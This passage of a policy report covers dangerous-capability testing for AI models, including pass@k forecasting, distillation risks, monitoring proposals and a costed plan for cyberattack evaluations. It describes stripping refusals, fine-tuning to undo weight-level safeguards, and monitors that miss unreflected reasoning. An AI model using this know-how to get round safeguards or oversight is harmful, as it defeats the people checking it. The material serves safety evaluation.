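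For repeated attempts at a task, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution. They fit its two parameters, α and β, to the number of successes on each task. The predicted share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. They also spend more of the attempts on the hardest tasks, which matter most when k is large. Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, including the one from Schaeffer and colleagues. But they assume that attempts are independent, so the method doesn't cover an agent that learns from its failures.

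Singh and Singh (2026) later showed how much such forecasts rely on their assumptions. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, they prove that n attempts at each task generally determine pass@k only up to k = n. More attempts at each task extend this range, but more tasks don't. The difficulty comes from tasks with success rates between about 1/k and 1/n, which a model will probably fail in all n attempts but solve at least once in k.

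Singh and Singh illustrated this with public data from Brown and colleagues, which includes 10,000 attempts at each problem. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the range of values for that share that a tester with only 16 or 64 attempts per problem could not rule out.

| Model and test | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
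|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, competition mathematics | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, competition mathematics | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, school mathematics | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, competitive programming | 71% | 50–78% | 71% |

These ranges assume that the tester has unlimited similar problems, so a real test with a hundred problems would leave more uncertainty. The 64-attempt results still suggest that a moderate increase in attempts can remove most of the ambiguity.

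Singh and Singh also tried the beta-distribution forecast with 64 attempts. It overestimated the unsolved share of competition mathematics by about a third for the smaller model and 43% for the larger one. For school mathematics, it predicted 0.001% unsolved when the true figure was about 0.2%. In a dangerous-capability test, overestimating the unsolved share is the worse error because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

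Singh and Singh recommend reporting the direct measurement, the possible range and the forecast separately. A forecast of likely success is a good reason to add safeguards or run more tests, but a forecast of failure depends too much on its assumptions to clear a model.

### Test students, and train one as a measuring instrument

The simplest remedy is to test each distilled model directly. Some developers already do this, though not always. OpenAI has rated its smaller models separately, but when it published two gpt-oss models, Wallace and colleagues focused their worst-case tests on the larger one.

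Direct tests don't show what a new teacher would add to other developers' models. To measure that, a company could train a reference student:

1. Choose a strong open-weight model and test its dangerous capabilities.
2. Ask the teacher, with its safeguards on, for ordinary answers in neighbouring subjects, such as harmless programming.
3. Train one copy of the open model on those answers and a control copy on the same number of answers from a model already on sale.
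4. Test both copies. The difference between them estimates what the new teacher adds.

Training the student costs little. If it uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on a billion tokens, training takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 170 hours on one H100 chip under the European Commission's assumptions. At $2 an hour, that is $340. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the teacher's answers would cost another $10,000, and the capability tests would probably cost more than both.

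Researchers have already carried out most of these steps. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open models on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless-looking prompts from fields close to a harmful task. The open models' harmful capabilities improved more when the safeguarded model was stronger and when they trained on more of its answers. A single small experiment therefore understates what a well-funded developer could achieve, so the company should repeat it with several amounts of data and report the results as a curve here too.

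Company practice is further behind. No developer appears to have published a reference-student test as part of a decision to release a teacher. Wallace and colleagues did train gpt-oss on successful attempts at hacking exercises by a forerunner of o3, which did not improve its results. But they were testing how dangerous the student could become, not whether the teacher was safe to release.

If a good coding model gets a bad result, the company could release it to software makers first, instead of withholding it, and watch for customers collecting answers in the riskiest subjects.

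### Decide in advance what will reopen the decision

Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a material change to the training data, post-training, model design, tools and agent abilities, or method of release should prompt a new test of whatever it affects. The developer controls all of these, so the list also needs to include outside events.

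A large fall in cost is one such event. If a model succeeds at a task 0.03% of the time and an attacker can afford 250 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 7%. If the price falls tenfold, the attacker can afford 2,500 attempts and the chance rises to 53%, with no change to the model. At an average fall of 13-fold a year, a trigger set at a tenfold fall would apply about every 11 months. Most of that fall comes from newer models, so the company should track the cheapest way to do the task with any available model.

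A better agent set-up is another reason to retest a model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques. A developer could then rerun its hardest unsolved tasks with any public set-up that clearly beats its own.

The third event is the release of a new open-weight student, or of any open model that may have been trained on the flagship's outputs. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, so a company could schedule a review four months after the flagship's release even if it hasn't noticed a rival open model. The company can also use the review to loosen restrictions, because limiting access to the flagship protects much less once anyone can download a model with the same skill.

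Frequent triggers could leave a company testing all the time. It can reduce the work by first rerunning only the few tasks closest to a dangerous threshold, then repeating the full evaluation only if those results change. A more serious weakness is that the company has a commercial reason to decide that a trigger hasn't occurred. It should therefore write down the numbers before release and give them to an outside evaluator.

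### What regulators could require now

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes adding three rules to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set, test dangerous capabilities at that budget, and log the model's full reasoning in high-risk uses. Caparelli Piochi argues that none of these rules requires a research breakthrough.

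Ansari studied the practical side by rating 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Fifteen of them rely on technology already in commercial use. Ansari based the ratings on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. The table pairs each of Caparelli Piochi's proposals with the closest mechanism in the study.

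| Proposal | How an auditor would check it | Closest mechanism in commercial use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the largest reasoning budget | Signed service specifications and logs | Counting tokens for each request | A customer who makes thousands of requests |
| Test at that budget | A benchmark run at several budgets | Reporting evaluation results | Independent proof of the results |
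| Log reasoning in high-risk uses | Access to the logs on request | Showing the model's written reasoning | Reasoning that the text doesn't reflect |

Commercial use means only that a major provider has the basic technology, not that a regulator could trust the result. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Cryptographic proof that a provider ran a particular model on a particular input needs perhaps five to ten more years of research. Running models inside secure hardware that can authenticate them could come within two or three years.

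The declared budget is the easiest of the three proposals to adopt, but it applies to one request, and an agent may make hundreds of requests for a single task. A test at the declared budget should therefore be the minimum. Caparelli Piochi also says that the inference compute behind an agent's work can far exceed the model's training compute. That can be true across all users but not for an ordinary task. DeepSeek-R1, the paper's main example, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With 37 billion parameters in use per token, as in DeepSeek-V3, a 100-million-token run takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or two millionths of the training compute. Regulators therefore can't find dangerous uses just by looking for runs that use as much compute as training.

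Caparelli Piochi says that the proposals don't cover distillation, and that for open-weight models a declared budget could only be a statement in the model card. Ansari also treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap.

### Govern systems, companies and cloud providers too

Goemans and colleagues want rules for other parts of the supply chain because developers cannot anticipate everything that users will build. A firm whose coding agent is far more capable than the model it is built on could test the agent itself. But the few such firms are hard to find among a very large number of harmless ones.

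Rules that apply to whole companies could require an internal review before anyone enables longer reasoning or a new agent set-up. They would also work for a teacher model that the company never sells. They do little about open-weight models, whose users may have no connection to the developer. Licensing could also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. For agents that act with little supervision, Goemans and colleagues suggest limits on what the agents can access and identifiers that show who is responsible for them.

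Cloud providers could check their customers' identities, screen some activity for signs of misuse and look for unusual amounts of inference. This is one of the few approaches that could reach people who run open-weight models on rented chips, though it would miss anyone who uses their own chips. Heavy use by an attacker may also look like heavy use by a software company, and privacy law may forbid closer inspection. Goemans and colleagues think the signals would work best in combination, such as a sudden rise in inference together with a warning from a content filter.

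Most of the researchers who wrote the paper, including Goemans, work at Google DeepMind, which many of these rules would cover. They accept that some of their ideas may prove infeasible.

Ruiloba Portilla's results support the objection that the base model still sets the main limit, and this is a good reason to give the flagship the largest tests. Those tests also provide early warning, because an open-weight model may be able to do with less compute, some months later, what a flagship can do today only with a very large compute budget. But testing the flagship does not show when weaker models have gained those capabilities, so they still need their own tests.

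### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall downloaded copies or see how people use them. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one.

They divide potential misusers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. An ordinary user doesn't need a professional team's skills to misuse a model, because a team can remove its safeguards once and publish the result. Testers should therefore examine the most dangerous version of the model that the strongest likely group could make.

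Safeguards inside the weights are fragile. Techniques meant to make these safeguards resist tampering have failed after fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Tse and colleagues consider it more durable to remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining, although a user can give the model the missing information later. Partial removal may achieve little. When OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

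Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model's weights can be released in full, a yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release, and a red model's release stops. Z.ai, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, used the gradual approach for GLM-5.3. It gave the model first to selected security partners for testing, then to customers through its own service, and released the weights last. GLM-5.3 built the Firefox exploits in Epoch AI's test, so the gradual release gave defenders some time but didn't remove the capability.

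Developers often argue that a release adds little to what people can already download. The argument is reasonable for one model, but Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn that a series of small steps can add up to a large one. A company can guard against this by comparing each release with the open models of a year earlier as well as the latest ones.

### A plan for three releases

Suppose a company has trained a flagship model and distilled a small student from it. The company will sell access to both and intends to publish the student's weights three months later. The plan below covers only cyberattacks. Its test set has two simulated networks and 40 tasks that involve writing exploits for private copies of software. Five of those tasks would be dangerous in themselves. The flagship costs $80 per 100 million tokens and the student costs $20.

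| | Flagship | Small student | Student's published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined attacker | Criminal group with $10,000 per task | The same group | Professional team with $1 million |
| Version to test | Refusals removed | Refusals removed | Refusals removed, then fine-tuned for hacking |
| Tokens per run | 50 million for exploits, 100 million for networks | Same | Same |
| First round | 10 runs of every task | 10 runs of every task | 10 runs of every task, also on the best existing open model |
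| Second round, on the five dangerous tasks | Up to 1,080 runs each | Up to 4,320 runs each | Up to 1,000 runs each, on both models |
| Highest inference cost | $234,000 | $220,000 | $109,000, plus fine-tuning |
| Decision rule | One confirmed success, or an unfinished curve, means release only with strong safeguards | Same, and the flagship's results can raise the risk rating but never lower it | Withhold the weights after any dangerous success that the existing model can't match, or if the curve is unfinished |
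| Test again when | Training resumes, the cost of a success falls tenfold, or a public agent set-up beats the company's own | Any of these happens, or the company distils it again | Before publication, a new open model or fine-tuning method appears |

The two second-round figures for the service come from the formula. With $10,000, an attacker can afford 250 runs of the flagship at $40 each or 1,000 runs of the student at $10 each, and the tester needs 4.3 times as many. Clearing the student costs as much as clearing the flagship, because the attacker also pays less per run. The tester stops work on a task after the first confirmed success, so the company pays the full amount only if the model keeps failing.

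All three sets of tests cost at most about $563,000 in inference. Fine-tuning could add up to $1 million if the company matches the imagined team's budget. For comparison, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour. If each test run takes five hours and the company can do 500 of them at once, the second round takes a little over two days for the flagship and nine days for the student.

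The company would also train a reference student on the flagship's ordinary programming answers before selling access. If that student solved a dangerous task that the control student could not, the company would give software makers access to the flagship first.

The rules for the published weights are stricter because the tests of those weights are weaker. After 1,000 failures, the student's true success rate on a task could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a team with $1 million could afford 100,000 attempts and would almost certainly succeed at least once. Showing that the team's chance of success is below 50% would cost the company $4.3 million per task. The company therefore has to rely on the comparison with existing models, which is fair only if the company fine-tunes those models as thoroughly as the student.

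An unfinished curve also leads to different decisions for the flagship and the weights. The company can start selling the flagship with strong safeguards while testing continues, since it can tighten them later. It should wait to publish the weights, because it can't take them back if someone later finds a better agent set-up. If that happens after publication, the company can still use the same set-up to find the flaws an attacker would find and report them to the software's makers.
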